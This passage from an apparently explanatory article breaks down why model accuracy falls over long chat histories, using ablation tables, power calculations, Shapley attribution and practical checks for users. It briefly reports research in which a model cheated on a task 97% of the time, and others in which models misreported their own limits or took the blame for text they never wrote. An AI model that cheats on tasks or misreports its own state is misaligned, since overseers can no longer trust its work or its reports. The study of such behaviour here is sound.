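| A fresh session | 90% | | |
| Neutral padding | 84% | 6 | Length |
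| The real history, error-free and calm | 82% | 2 | Real content, such as similar passages |
| The same history with its frustrated tone | 74% | 8 | Tone |
| The same history with its errors as well | 63% | 11 | Earlier mistakes |

Errors account for 41% of the total loss of 27 points, tone for 30%, length for 22% and real content for 7%. On these figures, a company that only shortened its chat histories might recover 6 of the 27 points.

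Some of the 11 points might come from the model copying a careless pattern, which is imitation. But some might come from false information in the transcript. If an earlier reply said that a function returns a list when it returns a number, a careful programmer who trusted the transcript would make mistakes too. To separate the two causes, the team could leave the errors in and add a line that warns of mistakes without giving the right values. Any recovery would show that the model could do better with the same faulty history.

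The small steps are also hard to measure. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An 80% chance of detecting the 11-point step at the usual 5% significance level requires about 280 runs per condition. The 8-point step requires about 420, and the 2-point step about 5,500. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces these numbers. Repeating one history thousands of times doesn't help much, because the result might be peculiar to that history.

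For the same reason, one disappointing chat is weak evidence of a decline. Şenol calculates that 20 turns of a single conversation can reliably reveal a drop from 80% accuracy only if the drop is at least about 24 percentage points. With 18 conversations, a drop of about 5 points can be reliably detected.

### Why the order changes the shares

The team restored the tone first and the errors second. To test the reverse order, it also needs a condition with a calm history that contains the errors. Suppose accuracy in that condition is 76%.

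| Order | Loss from tone | Loss from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tone first, then errors | 82 − 74 = 8 | 74 − 63 = 11 |
| Errors first, then tone | 76 − 63 = 13 | 82 − 76 = 6 |

Adding tone alone lowers the score by 8 points and adding errors alone lowers it by 6, but adding both lowers it by 19. The 5 points beyond the sum of 14 appear only when both are present, so they are counted toward whichever is added second. That one then looks like the bigger problem, although the measurements are the same in either order.

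Averaging over the two orders removes this accident:

- tone: (8 + 13) / 2 = 10.5 points
- errors: (11 + 6) / 2 = 8.5 points

The two averages still add up to 19. They are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each cause gets half of the 5 shared points. This is a fair convention, but it doesn't mean tone caused 2.5 of them. The team should also report the overlap, because removing either cause alone would recover all 5 points.

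The work grows quickly with more causes. Three causes that can each be present or absent give 8 conditions and 6 orders, while five give 32 conditions and 120 orders. Some combinations are also impossible; for example, an empty history can't contain errors. A team would probably vary two or three causes that it could do something about.

### Objections to the tests

**Rewriting the tone may change the information.** Luo and colleagues had a model rewrite short texts to sound frustrated and told it to keep every number, option and constraint, but 47 of the 400 rewrites failed a check for missing information. Some dropped an answer option or referred to "the same options as before". Such losses would be harder to spot in a long history.

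A user's anger at a correct answer also gives the model reason to think the answer was wrong. The calm version should therefore keep each rejection ("the third test still fails") and remove only the anger. When the history has no errors, the user should be angry about something else, such as a slow computer. Testing a calm paraphrase of the calm version would show how much rewording alone changes the score.

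Researchers with access to the network can change its internal activity instead of rewriting text, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Breaking Bad* (2026) did something similar in Qwen3.6-27B with a direction that represents a task going badly. On a task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, weakening this direction made it cheat less. But a large change left the model mostly unable to recognise failure, so this method can also damage the information the model uses.

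**The causes reinforce one another.** An error leads to a rejection, which leads to frustration, which may lead to another error. Tests that edit only the finished history measure how each of these affects the next reply, but they don't show that the first error caused everything that followed.

A researcher can measure that by correcting one early reply and letting the session continue from there. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 237 chats that had gone badly, but instead of correcting earlier replies, they replaced them one at a time with "Acknowledged". In 63.7% of the chats, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements made no difference. They also replayed the user's original messages, so any annoyance at a reply stayed in the chat after that reply was replaced. To capture the whole chain, the experiment has to let the user, or a model playing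 the user, react to the corrected reply.

**A model's statement that it is tired is evidence about its style, but weak evidence about the cause of a decline.** A transcript in which someone seems exhausted makes "I'm tired" a likely next line, whatever is happening in the network. Models also describe their own limits badly. The puzzle-solving models that Igbinedion and colleagues studied wrote that they had too little room when they had enough.

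A model may accept responsibility for text it never wrote. After Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated passages, the model once apologised for its "unrelated garbage text". It was using the transcript to explain its past, and it would have to explain its fatigue the same way.

A model nearing a real token limit might wrap up as a person would, so length and imitation would both be involved. In tests by Devoto and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer after a warning that a 64,000-token budget was nearly full. The warning was true, so this result can't show whether the model reacted to the wording or to the long input.

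Varying the actual and the stated context space separately would show whether a model wraps up early because of the input or because of a message about how much space is left. The test needs four conditions: plenty of space or little, each paired with a message that plenty or little remains. If the model wraps up early whenever the message reports little space, the message is the trigger. If it does so only when the context is nearly full, regardless of the message, the input is the more likely cause.

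Cognition, Devin's developer, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much context it had left and enabled a one-million-token window as a remedy, according to fischerafael in *The model that learned to worry*. As a test, this would isolate the effect of the model's estimate only if the session stayed below the old limit.

### Three cheap checks

Few users will run hundreds of edited histories, but they can learn something from one bad reply in a few minutes.

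A user can start by regenerating the reply about five times without changing anything in the chat. If some of the new replies are good, the model can still do the task at that point in the chat, and the first reply may have been bad luck. If they all make the same mistake, something in the chat history is probably causing it, or the task is too hard for the model.

Next, they can return to the same point and add one line that contains no new information about the task, such as "There is plenty of time and room. Earlier replies may contain mistakes, so work this out afresh." This makes the chat slightly longer, so if the replies reliably improve, length was not the main obstacle. Repeating the facts of the task in this line would spoil the test, because a model that struggles with long inputs would benefit from having those facts near the end. If the line helps, trying its two sentences separately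 can show whether the mention of time and room or the warning about mistakes made the difference.

Finally, the user can open a new session with a short summary of the facts, the current state of the work and the request, leaving out the complaints and failed attempts. A developer should use the same model and settings as before. If the answer is good, the user can continue in the new session, even without knowing what was wrong with the old one. If the answer is still poor, the long history was probably not the main problem, and the next things to check are the summary, the task and the settings.
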